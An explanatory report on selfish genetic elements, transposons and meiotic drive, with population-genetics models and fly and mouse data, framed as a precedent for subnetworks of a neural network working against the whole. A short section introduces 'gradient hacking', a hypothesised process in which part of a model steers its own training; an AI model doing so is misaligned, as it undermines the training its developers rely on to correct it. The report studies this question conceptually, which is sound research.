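# Selfish genetic elements and cancer as precedents for parts of a neural network working against the whole

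## What does it mean for a part to gain at the expense of the whole?

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission to later generations even when this harms the organism carrying it or does nothing for it. Biologists have described such elements in most groups of organisms. Some, called transposons, can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Others bias the production of eggs or sperm so that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit them, a process called meiotic drive. Cancer is a related case inside a single body, where the descendants of one cell multiply and damage the organism. In recent years, some researchers who study AI training have asked whether something similar could happen inside a neural network.

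A well-studied example is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of genes that some fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) carry on one of their two copies of chromosome 2. In males, it kills sperm that received the other copy. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) bred flies with a strong form of it. Males without a gene that blocks the killing passed the Distorter chromosome to all of their offspring, instead of the usual half. But these males were less fertile, leaving 104 offspring each, compared with 225 for males with a blocking gene.

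Most populations of this species around the world contain the Distorter chromosome, even though a male that carries it loses half his offspring. We would expect natural selection to remove such males, because it favours organisms that leave more descendants. Organisms usually leave more descendants when their genes work well together, so we would also expect genomes to consist of cooperating parts.

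### Genes, cells and three kinds of fitness

Most animals carry their chromosomes, the long molecules that hold their DNA, in pairs, one from each parent. A gene sits at a particular place on a chromosome and often comes in several variants, called alleles, so the two chromosomes in a pair may carry different ones. Eggs and sperm receive only one chromosome from each pair. The cell divisions that produce them, called meiosis, normally give each variant a 50% chance of reaching any given egg or sperm. Biologists sometimes call meiosis "fair" for this reason (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). When meiosis is fair, a variant can leave more copies only if its carriers leave more offspring, so what is good for the gene is also good for the organism.

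The cells that can pass DNA to the next generation form the germline, and all the other cells of the body, such as those in skin, liver and blood, form the soma. A mutation in a liver cell is normally lost when the body dies, even if a tumour has made many copies of it. A selfish element in the germline can pass to offspring and spread through a species.

Fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a unit leaves, therefore means little until one names the unit. An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. A cell's fitness within a body is its expected number of descendant cells (all the cells descended from one cell form a clone). A gene variant's fitness is the number of copies of itself that each present copy leaves. *Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 post on natural selection and AI from the research programme MATS, gives the standard bookkeeping. Suppose that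 variant $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of all copies, and that each of its copies leaves $w_i$ copies on average. Its fraction in the next generation is

$$p_i' = p_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the $w$'s over all the competing variants, each weighted by its share. The variant's share grows when $w_i$ exceeds $\bar w$ and shrinks when it falls below. The fertility of the organism does not appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on the $w$'s, and fair meiosis is what normally ties the two together.

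The fly numbers show how the tie can break. Where a gene blocks the killing, a little over half of the 225 offspring inherit the Distorter chromosome, or roughly 120. Without the block, practically all of the 104 do. So within a single brood the killing gives the chromosome no extra copies, and may even cost it a few. What changes is the other side of the ledger, since the ordinary chromosome goes from about 100 copies to almost none. A part can raise its share by pulling $\bar w$ down as well as by pushing its own $w$ up. (Across a whole population the sum is more complicated, because the broods of other males count too.)

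### Weights, loss and subnetworks

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one and computes a single number, the loss, which is lower when the output is better. Gradient descent is the method that then changes the weights. It works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

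$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes (one for each weight), and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times.

A subnetwork is a subset of the weights that together carry out some computation. Subnetworks are easiest to see in small networks with simple tasks. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can represent the numbers as points on circles of many different frequencies. The researchers found that an untrained network already contains faint versions of many of these circles, but only a few survive training. Circles that start with a strong signal and a large gradient are more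 likely to survive. More circles survived when the researchers gave the network more room by widening the layer that represents the numbers.

Ding and colleagues took their language from ecology, and it fits because parts of one network compete for limited resources and some lose. But the circles are rival solutions to the same task, and the network learns to add. Competition between parts is also common in organisms, and most of it does the organism no harm. A network resembles the fly only if it has something more specific than competition.

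### Defection without intentions

In this report, a part defects when its share rises relative to rival parts of the same whole because of an effect that lowers the whole's fitness or performance. Fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring, and performance is how well a network does on its training task, so harm to the network means a higher loss.

The definition does not involve any aim, knowledge or plan. Writing about genes has always relied on such words. Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) popularised the gene-centred view of evolution, allowed himself to write of genes as if they had conscious aims only if one could always "translate our sloppy language back into respectable terms", in a passage that Ågren and Clark quote. The translation is easy for *Segregation Distorter*, because one can count the offspring and how many of them carry the chromosome.

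Microbiologists use "defection" somewhat differently. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, a study of cooperation in microbes, a strain defects if it contributes much less than its fellows to some cooperative trait, and it cheats if it also gains an advantage over the cooperators by doing so. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* applies the same distinction to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. A strain is a defector if it makes significantly fewer spores on its own than its ancestor, and a cheater if it also outdoes its partner in a mixture by exploiting it. Defection in the sense used here is closer to what these papers call cheating, except that the loser is the whole to which the part belongs and need not be a neighbouring strain. Their method still carries over well, because spore counts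 can identify defectors and cheaters without any appeal to motives.

Malfunction is the most common of several other things that can look like defection. A mutation that cripples the sperm carrying it lowers a male's fertility, as *Segregation Distorter* does by crippling the sperm that don't carry it. But the mutation also lowers its own transmission, so selection tends to remove it. Similarly, showing that a subnetwork computes something wrongly and raises the loss establishes only that it is faulty. To call it defection, one would also have to show that training strengthens the subnetwork because of its harmful effect.

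That last requirement excludes passenger genes. Distorter chromosomes often contain inversions, segments that have flipped end to end, which keep the genes involved in the killing together from one generation to the next. Any other gene in the flipped segment is inherited with them, so its share rises with theirs even if it has no effect. A passenger can also harm the fly, since damaging mutations tend to build up in such segments, but it still does not defect, because the harm plays no part in its gain. This is probably the hardest distinction to apply in practice. It calls for an intervention, such as deleting the suspected gene and leaving its neighbours in place. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the main driving gene out of a Distorter chromosome, and the proportion of offspring inheriting the chromosome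 fell to 54%.

An outside parasite, such as a tapeworm, gains at its host's expense but reproduces independently. A transposon or a tumour cell belongs to the body it harms, and the body's own machinery copies it. The boundary is slightly blurred, since the *P* element, a well-known transposon, probably entered *D. melanogaster* from a related species and has been part of its genome since. The definition depends on how the element is copied now, whatever its origin.

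### The selfish DNA papers of 1980

The idea that genetic material might persist without serving its carrier dates back to at least 1945, when the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote that certain extra chromosomes in plants "need only be useful to themselves". The idea reached a wide audience on 17 April 1980, when *Nature* printed two papers on it back to back.

The amount of DNA in a species' cells bears little relation to how complex the species seems: some lilies and salamanders have up to twenty times the human amount. Most biologists of the time looked for some benefit to the organism that would explain the surplus. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, in "Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution", argued that no such benefit was necessary. In a passage that White (2012) quotes in *Quote of the day*, they describe cells as environments in which DNA sequences can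 themselves replicate, mutate and evolve. They argue that if a mutation makes a sequence more likely to survive there without affecting the organism, such sequences will "inevitably arise", and their presence needs no further explanation. They called this non-phenotypic selection, meaning selection that bypasses the organism's traits.

Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's traits. They also estimated its harm to the organism. If the disadvantage were simply proportional to the extra DNA, 1,000 superfluous letters in a genome of a billion would lower fitness by one part in a million. Selection this weak would take several million generations to clear the sequence away, and meanwhile the sequence could go on copying itself. Competition between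 organisms limits the spread, since those with far too much of this DNA would fall behind. Orgel and Crick called the extreme case, in which a segment expands unchecked until its carriers die out, a "cancer" of the genome, but added that nobody knew whether this ever happens in nature.

By the definition above, much of the DNA that these papers described hardly defects at all. Orgel and Crick called it a "slight burden" and compared it to a not-too-harmful parasite, and some of it might even turn out to be useful. The category of selfish genetic elements is therefore broader than that of defecting parts, because it includes nearly harmless repeats as well as the sperm killers. The name dates from 1988, when John Werren and colleagues published the first major review to bring the known kinds together. The two *Nature* papers had met considerable resistance, but the argument is over, at least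 for transposons. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, call that part of the story "the stuff of textbooks" and argue that biologists still underrate the other part, meiotic drive.

### Why the comparison reached AI

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes, each judged by its immediate result, and under some conditions the resemblance is exact. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves this for a process that randomly changes one network's weights and keeps or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how it affects the loss. As the changes become very small, this process becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise. Selection for fit organisms has nonetheless produced sperm killers and tumours, so training for low loss might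 also produce parts of a network that gain at the expense of the whole.

*Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) argues that any search that uses only local information has weaknesses, and that a pattern that happens to exploit one may set off a feedback loop that strengthens the pattern further. Its examples include "greedy genes", variants that bias inheritance in their own favour, but it leaves open when such loops arise. *Genes did misalignment first* (Elmore, 2025) compares meiotic drive with "gradient hacking", a hypothetical process in which part of a model influences how training changes it. *Fruit of Preterition* expresses a hope of applying a theory of conflict between genes and organisms to the circuits inside Claude, Anthropic's language model.

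The proof that makes the comparison attractive also gives a reason to doubt it. It concerns a single network, with no population, in which each change is accepted or rejected according to the loss of the whole network. Nothing in it corresponds to a part copying itself, which selfish DNA, driving chromosomes and tumour cells all depend on. A subnetwork can grow stronger or weaker during training, but it would take further argument to show that this amounts to a "share" that one part can win from another.

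Which conditions allow a part of an organism to spread while harming the organism, and does a subnetwork trained by gradient descent meet any of them? Specifically, can training strengthen a subnetwork because of an effect that makes the whole network perform worse?

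## How do transposons spread when they harm their host?

A transposon spreads by inserting new copies of itself elsewhere in its host's DNA, whereas *Segregation Distorter* spreads by killing rival sperm. If a transposon inserts a new copy in a germline cell, the animal can pass on more copies than it inherited. The new copy may land in a gene the animal needs, so the same insertion can help the transposon spread and harm the animal.

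### Cut-and-paste and copy-and-paste

Biologists sort transposons into two classes by how they move. One class, the DNA transposons, mostly moves by cut-and-paste. The transposon contains a gene for an enzyme called transposase, which the cell makes like any other protein. Transposase binds to the two ends of the transposon, cuts it out of the chromosome and inserts it elsewhere.

A DNA transposon that cuts itself out and moves elsewhere can still gain a copy, because of how the cell repairs the gap. A cell preparing to divide has already duplicated its DNA, so an identical stretch that still contains the transposon lies close to the broken one. Cells often repair a break by copying from an intact match. If the cell does that here, the transposon ends up at both its old site and its new one. Some transposons make this repair more likely by encoding a second enzyme that cuts the empty site,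 which prompts the cell to copy the transposon back in (Kojima 2026, *When Homing Endonuclease Meets Transposon*). A DNA transposon can also gain a copy by jumping while the cell is duplicating its DNA, from a stretch the cell has already copied to one it hasn't reached yet.

The other class, the retrotransposons, moves by copy-and-paste. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, as it does with ordinary genes. An enzyme called reverse transcriptase then copies the RNA back into DNA, which goes into the genome at a new site. The original stays in place, so each insertion adds a copy.

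Over long periods these additions accumulate. Transposons make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants, according to Ågren and Clark, and Presgraves and colleagues describe them as the largest single component of many genomes. The usual figure for humans is about 45%, but some estimates are higher because very old copies are hard to recognise. *Transposable elements in clonal lineages* (Nuzhdin and Petrov, 2003) gives a range of 10–90% across species and places humans towards the top. The human genome contains some 500,000 copies of one retrotransposon family, LINE-1 (Blumenstiel, 2019, *Birth, School, Work, Death, and Resurrection*).

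### Why sex lets a harmful element spread

In 1982 the geneticist Donal Hickey showed in "Selfish DNA: a sexually-transmitted nuclear parasite" that a transposon can do a surprisingly large amount of harm to its host and still spread.

In a sexual population of constant size, each parent has two offspring on average, because every offspring has two parents. Take a rare gene variant that sits on one chromosome of a pair. It reaches half of its carrier's offspring, so each carrier leaves one carrier and the variant holds steady. Now suppose that an element reaches a fraction $k$ of its carrier's eggs or sperm, and that it lowers the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction $s$. While the element is rare, each carrier leaves on average

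$$2k(1-s)$$

carriers. The element spreads if this number exceeds one. With fair inheritance, $k$ is one half and any cost at all is enough to stop it. With $k = 1$, it spreads at any cost below one half. An element that destroyed 40% of its carriers' fertility would still leave 1.2 carriers for every one in the generation before. Its advantage disappears once everybody has it, but the loss of fertility remains.

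A transposon raises $k$ by having copies in several places in the genome. A single copy reaches half of the eggs or sperm. Copies on two different chromosomes raise $k$ to 75%, because only a quarter of the eggs or sperm receive neither, and copies on five raise it to about 97%. The transposon can then spread even if it reduces its host's fitness by up to 48%. But each offspring inherits only about half of its parent's copies, so transposition has to make up the difference in every generation. The tolerable loss of fitness therefore has a ceiling of one half, and only a transposon that jumps very often could come near it.

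The result is different for organisms that reproduce without sex. In a constant population, each parent leaves one descendant on average, and a carrier leaves $1 - s$. All of the carrier's descendants already have the element, so making more copies adds harm without creating new carriers. Clones without the element therefore outgrow clones with it, however small $s$ is. In sexual species, each mating can bring the element together with a genome that lacked it. Bestor (1999), in *Sex brings transposons and genomes into conflict*, therefore predicted that species that never have sex should contain no active transposons if transposons harm them at all.

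The evidence for that prediction is mixed. In the computer simulations of *Transposable elements promote the evolution of genome streamlining*, transposons died out in strictly clonal populations and became numerous in sexual ones. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that seem to have gone without sex for millions of years, appear to have lost most of the transposons that other animals have. But some other asexual species carry as many transposons as their sexual relatives. Theory allows for this, because sex also helps selection remove transposons. Sex shuffles chromosomes, so some individuals inherit unusually many copies, and when those individuals leave few offspring, many copies disappear together.

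Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so researchers have used it to test whether transposons need sex to persist. In *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements*, Chen and Zhang (2021) found almost no change in 40 asexual populations, where transposons made up 3.37% of the genome at the start and 3.35% after 1,000 generations. Bast, Jaron and colleagues (2019), in *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations*, had studied other populations and reported that the amount of transposon DNA fell by about 30% in roughly 1,000 generations without sex, but stayed level in populations that mated from time to time. Chen and Zhang attributed that fall to poor data. In some samples, the sequencing had covered each stretch of DNA fewer than 20 times on average, too few to find all the transposons, and the fall disappeared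 when those samples were excluded.

Chen and Zhang's correction is convincing, but it doesn't weaken Hickey's argument much, because his result concerns elements that harm their carriers. They also found that selection against transposons in yeast is weak at best, and a nearly harmless element can persist in a clone for a very long time.

### How harm grows with the number of copies

Hickey's argument explains how a harmful element can get into a population, but not why its copies don't then multiply until the population dies out. That depends partly on the kind of harm they do, and Nuzhdin and Petrov distinguish three kinds. Most obviously, a transposon can break a gene, and transposons cause up to half of the visible mutations in *Drosophila*. The RNA and proteins they encode can also be harmful, since their DNA-cutting enzymes may nick the chromosomes in the wrong places.

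The remaining kind of harm is faulty recombination. During meiosis, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and swap matching segments. Two copies of a transposon match each other even when they sit at different places, so the cell sometimes swaps segments between the wrong sites. The resulting chromosomes may lack some genes and carry others twice, which is often fatal to the offspring. This harm grows faster than the number of copies because it depends on the number of pairs they form. Going from ten copies to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

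Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1983), in *The population dynamics of transposable elements*, showed that selection alone can hold the number of copies steady only if each further copy does more harm than the one before. Suppose each copy produces $u$ new copies per generation and disappears from its site with probability $v$. An average individual with $n$ copies then gains $n(u-v)$ copies per generation. If every copy lowered fitness by the same proportion $s$, selection would remove about $ns$ copies per generation. Both quantities are proportional to $n$, so they can't balance at any particular number. The element would either increase without limit or die out, depending on whether $u - v$ is larger or smaller than $s$.

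The simplest curve with this property is

$$\ln w = -\frac{t n^2}{2},$$

where $w$ is the organism's fitness relative to one without the element, and $t$ is a constant that sets how steeply the harm grows. An additional copy lowers the logarithm of fitness by about $tn$. Selection shifts the average of a trait by this slope multiplied by the variance, meaning how much individuals differ. If the copies are scattered over many possible sites, the variance in copy number is close to the average $n$ itself. Selection therefore removes about $tn \times n$ copies per generation, and the change in the average is

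$$\Delta n \approx n(u - v) - t n^2.$$

This is zero when $\hat n = (u-v)/t$.

Suppose $u - v = 0.0001$, which is realistic because *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host* gives a rate of about one jump per 10,000 copies per generation in *Drosophila*. If $t = 0.000002$, the balance lies at 50 copies, and fitness is $e^{-0.0025}$, a loss of about 0.25%. Here $t$ can be read as the chance that a pair of copies produces a fatal swap. Fifty copies form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair had a two-in-a-million chance of producing one, the total would be almost the same 0.25%. A population can evidently carry dozens of copies with a loss of fitness that few experiments could detect. For all the transposons in a genome together, Nuzhdin and Petrov cite a predicted loss of 0.5–5%.

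New insertions look much more harmful when measured in experiments. Nuzhdin and Petrov collected experiments in which researchers bred flies in very small groups, or under other conditions that sheltered new insertions from selection. Each insertion lowered fitness by an average of between 0.4% and 2%, whereas the fiftieth copy in the worked example lowers it by only 0.01%. Both figures can be right if a few insertions cause most of the harm. Selection removes these quickly from large wild populations, and the remaining copies each lower fitness by perhaps 0.001–0.01%. Studying only the insertions found in wild flies therefore underestimates the harm transposition does.

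Selection this weak also works only in large populations. Among a few thousand animals, chance matters more than a 0.01% reduction in fitness, and harmful copies can accumulate until every individual carries them. In theory, this accumulation could drive some small populations extinct within 500 generations.

The number of copies can also level off because jumps become rarer as copies accumulate. The increase then stops when the jump rate $u$ has fallen to the loss rate $v$, even if the element does no harm. Charlesworth and Charlesworth simulated this with a jump rate that started at 0.01 per copy and declined as the number of copies rose, and a constant loss rate of 0.005. Their formula predicted 20 copies, and in most of the simulations the average settled at 19 or slightly above. A steady copy number therefore doesn't by itself show that selection is holding a transposon back.

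### The P element in two species of fly

The first evidence of the best-documented invasion came from laboratory crosses. In the mid-1970s, population geneticists mated wild *D. melanogaster* males with females from strains kept in laboratories since the early 1900s. *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition* reports that many of the offspring were sterile, with poorly developed ovaries or testes, and that they had high rates of mutation and rearranged chromosomes. The reverse cross, between laboratory males and wild females, produced normal offspring.

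The wild flies had a DNA transposon, the *P* element, that the laboratory flies lacked. A female that carries it supplies her eggs with small RNAs that silence it. A laboratory female's eggs lack these RNAs, so *P* elements that arrive with the sperm jump unchecked in her offspring and kill the cells that would have become eggs or sperm.

Those laboratory strains had preserved the species as it was before the *P* element arrived. The element likely came from *D. willistoni*, a fly native to Central and South America. *D. melanogaster* entered that fly's range only within the last two centuries. *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer* reports that the two species' lineages separated about 54 million years ago, yet their *P* elements differ by only one DNA letter out of about 2,900. If both species had inherited the element from a common ancestor, there would be far more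 differences. How the DNA crossed between the species is unknown.

The spread took a few decades. Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues (2025) report in *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* that strains collected around 1950 lack the element and most collected around 1980 have it. The starting date is less certain than this suggests, because *Different patterns of P transposon and blood retrotransposon distribution* dates the earliest American strain with *P* elements to 1938, and the earliest from Russia and France to 1966 and 1967. On either dating, the element spread across several continents within a human lifetime, even though it can sterilise its carriers' offspring.

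The P element has since spread through a sister species, *D. simulans*, where it was rare in strains from about 2006 and abundant by about 2014. Yoshitake, Inomata and colleagues (2018), in *The P element invaded rapidly and caused hybrid dysgenesis in natural populations*, examined 63 Japanese lines established between 1976 and 2015 and found it only from 2008 onwards. The element also harmed its new host. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, tested 181 strains in crosses, and about 20% of them produced defects like those in *D. melanogaster*.

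*D. simulans* escaped the *P* element for 30 to 50 years, even though both it and *D. melanogaster* live around people all over the world. Its *P* element differs from the usual *D. melanogaster* version by one DNA letter, and Wierzbicki and colleagues suspected that the element might have needed this change to spread in *D. simulans*. They injected both versions into flies of both species descended from strains of the 1950s. For each combination, they set up three populations of 250 flies, 25 of them carrying the element, and followed them for about 60 generations. The unchanged version spread easily through *D. simulans*, so the delay was probably just the wait for a rare transfer between species.

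In these experiments the number of copies per set of chromosomes levelled off after 20 to 30 generations, at around 20 in *D. melanogaster* and usually 10–15 in *D. simulans*. If each of the 25 founding flies had a single copy, the average in *D. melanogaster* rose about 400-fold in about 30 generations, or roughly 20% per generation. Established transposons jump at about one two-thousandth of that rate. This rapid rise and plateau looks much more like transposition slowing down than like the gentle balance in the worked example, and it fits what biologists know about the flies' silencing RNAs.

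One of the invasions failed. The version that had spread through wild *D. simulans* disappeared from the laboratory populations of that species within a few generations, and the researchers had to use data from their earlier experiments instead. Such failures are common. Blumenstiel gives the chance that a newly arrived element establishes itself as about $2(u - s)$, where $u$ is the rate of jumps per copy and $s$ is now the average harm from one insertion. At the normal rate of 0.0001, the chance is at most 1 in 5,000. At a rate of 0.2, it could be as high as 40%. The invasions that biologists see are therefore likely to involve elements that jumped very often at the start, when they also do the most damage.

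The *P* element jumps only in the germline. Cells there remove a segment from its RNA before making transposase, while other cells leave the segment in and make a protein that blocks transposition. A jump in a wing or gut cell could harm the fly but wouldn't add a copy that its offspring could inherit.

### Why most old copies no longer move

Nearly all transposon DNA in an old genome is inert. Some copies never worked, because reverse transcription often stops early and inserts only a fragment. Others stopped moving when the host silenced them and then decayed through mutation, which Ågren and Clark say can take millions of years. A fly with a broken transposase gene is no worse off, so selection among flies doesn't keep the gene intact.

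Selection among the copies does little to preserve the transposase gene. Transposase acts on any element whose ends it recognises, so a copy with a broken gene can still move if a working copy elsewhere in the genome supplies the enzyme. Many *P* elements in wild flies are missing much of their middle and depend on intact copies for the enzyme. *Alu*, a short human element, similarly depends on enzymes from a different element, LINE-1. When dependent copies become numerous, they take up most of the enzyme and the working copies rarely move. In laboratory populations of flies, this process wiped out the element *mariner* in fewer than 100 generations.

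The 45% of the human genome that comes from transposons is thus mostly left over from past spread. An inert copy no longer gains, so it has stopped defecting in the sense defined earlier, even if it still does some harm. Hosts have put a few of these remnants to use. In mammals, usually only one or a few LINE-1 lineages are multiplying at any time.

A family of transposons lasts within a species only while its working copies multiply faster than mutation disables them. LINE-1 has lasted this way since early in the history of mammals, although it has died out in the rhinoceros and in some bats and rodents. Other families persist by moving to a new species before they die out in the old one. Blumenstiel cites a survey of nearly 200 insect genomes that found more than 2,000 such transfers within about 10 million years.

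## How can a gene spread by biasing inheritance?

A meiotic driver spreads only by reaching more than the usual half of its carrier's offspring. Unlike a transposon, it usually stays in one place on one chromosome. Some drivers disable the gametes (eggs, sperm or spores) that lack them. Others act while an egg is forming and raise their own chance of ending up in it.

### Disabling the gametes that lack the driver

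A gene that spreads by killing gametes must spare the ones that carry it. This is difficult because all the gametes descend from the same parent cells and start out with much the same contents. The *wtf* genes of fission yeast do it with a poison and an antidote, which Edvalson and Larracuente (2025) describe in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*. When two yeast cells mate, the fused cell goes through meiosis and forms four spores. If only one parent had a particular *wtf* gene, two of the four spores inherit it. The poison reaches all four spores and kills the two without the gene. The antidote protects the other two by moving the poison into storage compartments called vacuoles.

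The damage is greater when each parent has a *wtf* gene that the other lacks. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, only a quarter of the spores inherit both antidotes. Wild strains of fission yeast have different sets of *wtf* genes, and some crosses between them are sterile.

The *t* haplotype of house mice is a much larger driver, a variant of about a third of chromosome 17. It is some 40 million DNA letters long, and mice inherit it as a single block. Developing sperm are connected by bridges that let many proteins through. At least four genes in the *t* haplotype act early, and their products reach all the sperm, where they disturb an enzyme that controls how the tail beats. Later, the sperm that inherited the *t* haplotype make an altered version of the enzyme, which stays inside them and partly restores normal swimming. The other sperm survive. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*,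 a review of biased inheritance in mammals, reports that a carrier male ejaculates equal numbers of both kinds, but those without the *t* haplotype beat their tails vigorously and make little progress. About 90% of his offspring inherit the *t* haplotype, and in some cases up to 99% do. A carrier female passes it to the usual half of her offspring.

The main gene of *Segregation Distorter*, the fly driver, is a shortened duplicate of an ordinary gene. Its protein acts on *Responder*, a long run of repeated DNA on the ordinary chromosome. A maturing sperm has to pack its DNA very tightly, and in sperm with a sensitive *Responder* this packing fails and the sperm die. Sperm with the Distorter chromosome have no antidote, but they survive because they lack a sensitive *Responder*.

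### Getting into the egg

In female animals, meiosis also produces four sets of chromosomes, but only one goes into the egg. The other three end up in small cells (polar bodies) that leave no descendants. A chromosome that reaches the egg more often than its partner therefore gains an advantage without killing anything.

The cell separates its chromosomes with the spindle, a set of protein fibres that attach to each chromosome at a region called the centromere. In mice, some centromeres are larger than others and bind more of the proteins that the fibres attach to. The two sides of the spindle differ, and the larger centromeres more often turn towards the side that will become the egg. In monkeyflowers, a greatly expanded centromere biases its own inheritance in a similar way.

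Maize has a driver, *abnormal chromosome 10*, that doesn't depend on the normal centromere. It contains several huge blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, and genes for motor proteins that travel along the spindle fibres. Early in meiosis it swaps segments with the ordinary chromosome 10, which leaves each chromosome with one strand that has the knobs and one that doesn't. When the strands separate, the motor proteins pull the knobbed ones quickly to the outer ends of the spindle. The egg develops from an outermost cell, so it usually receives a knobbed strand. A plant with one copy of the chromosome passes it to about 70–83% of the offspring from its eggs.

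Only one of the four products of meiosis becomes an egg, with or without drive, so this kind of drive need not reduce the number of eggs, but it can do harm in other ways. Maize plants with two copies of *Abnormal chromosome 10* make fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Presgraves and colleagues report in their review that only about 6% of maize lines carry the chromosome.

### How much harm a driver can do and still spread

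The condition that Hickey's argument gave for transposons also applies to drivers. A rare driver that reaches a fraction $k$ of its carriers' offspring, and lowers the number of those offspring by a fraction $s$, spreads if

$$2k(1-s) > 1.$$

A driver that reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring can spread even if it reduces the carriers' fertility by 30%. Each carrier leaves an average of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 1.26$ carriers, and at that rate their number grows tenfold in ten generations. If two copies reduce fertility no more than one does, the driver keeps spreading until every individual has two copies and the population has lost 30% of its fertility.

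This calculation assumes drive in both sexes. If only males transmit the driver at rate $k$ and females transmit it to half of their offspring, the average transmission is $(k + \tfrac{1}{2})/2$, and the condition becomes $(k + \tfrac{1}{2})(1-s) > 1$. With the same numbers, $1.4 \times 0.7 = 0.98$, so the driver slowly disappears. With this $k$, a driver that acts in one sex can spread despite a fertility loss of up to about 29%, compared with 44% for one that acts in both.

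Killing gametes can also reduce the carrier's number of offspring. Suppose that a driver destroys every gamete without it, and that this halves the carrier's offspring. Then $k = 1$, $s = 0.5$, and each carrier leaves exactly one carrier, the same as with fair inheritance. The driver can still increase its share by removing rivals, but this hardly changes the population's average while the driver is rare. Most sperm killers do better because males make far more sperm than they need. Losing half of the sperm reduces the number of offspring by much less than half, at least if no other male's sperm is present.

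The strong form of *Segregation Distorter* that Chang and colleagues tested falls slightly short of the average of one carrier per carrier that it needs to avoid declining. Males in which it worked unhindered had 54% fewer offspring than males with a blocking gene, but passed it to all of them, which gives $2 \times 1 \times 0.46 = 0.92$ carriers per male. Female carriers leave one each, so the average is 0.96. This is only a rough guide, because it treats males with a blocking gene as ordinary males, and laboratory fertility may differ from fertility in the wild. But it makes the rarity of *Segregation Distorter* less surprising. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009) reports that distorter chromosomes make up only 1–5% of second chromosomes in most populations. Suppressor genes also hold them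 back.

### Why so few wild mice carry the t haplotype

The *t* haplotype spreads easily when rare. If $k = 0.9$ in males and carrying the haplotype does not reduce fitness, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. However, most versions contain a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies, and these embryos become more common as the haplotype spreads.

To find where the increase stops, let $x$ be the fraction of adults that carry one *t* haplotype. No adult has two. Carrier females put it into half of their eggs and carrier males into a fraction $k$ of their working sperm, so it is present in $x/2$ of all eggs and $kx$ of all working sperm. If mating is random, a fraction $kx^2/2$ of embryos inherit two copies and die, and a fraction $x/2 + kx - kx^2$ inherit one. Among the survivors, the fraction of carriers is

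$$x' = \frac{x/2 + kx - kx^2}{1 - kx^2/2}.$$

Setting $x' = x$ and simplifying gives $(1-x)^2 = (1-k)/k$, so the balance lies at

$$\hat x = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-k}{k}}.$$

With fair inheritance this is zero, and with $k = 1$ every living mouse would be a carrier. At $k = 0.9$ the square root is one third, so two thirds of adults should carry the *t* haplotype. Four in nine matings would then be between two carriers, and 45% of the embryos from those matings would die, which is a fifth of all embryos in the population. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a similar loss in matings between carriers, with litters falling from about seven pups to four.

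A model of this kind dates from 1957, and surveys of wild mice have contradicted it ever since. *Fitness effects of a selfish gene (the Mus t complex)* (Carroll, Meagher and colleagues, 2004) cites two such surveys. One found the *t* haplotype in 6.2% of 3,263 mice from 63 populations in the United States, Australia and Europe, and the other found it in 12% of 1,068 Danish mice.

Measurements rule out weaker drive in the wild as the explanation for the difference, at least in the populations that researchers have studied most closely. Free-living males in a barn near Zurich transmitted the *t* haplotype to about 90% of their offspring, as laboratory males do. Suppressors of the drive also seem to be rare. Something must therefore reduce the number of offspring that carriers have.

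One possible explanation for the drive's rarity is competition between the sperm of different males. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, followed the Zurich mice for four and a half years and found that 11.8% of 3,126 newborns were carriers, where the simple model predicted 66%. Nearly half of the 682 litters had more than one father, and they estimated that females had mated with several males in 61% of cases. The drive disables some of a carrier male's sperm. He still has enough when he is a female's only mate, but the loss puts him at a disadvantage when another male's sperm are present. If only the number of working sperm mattered, he would fertilise about 36% of the eggs in competition with an ordinary male. In laboratory trials, carriers sired only 11% of the offspring, so the drive seems to damage their remaining sperm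 too.

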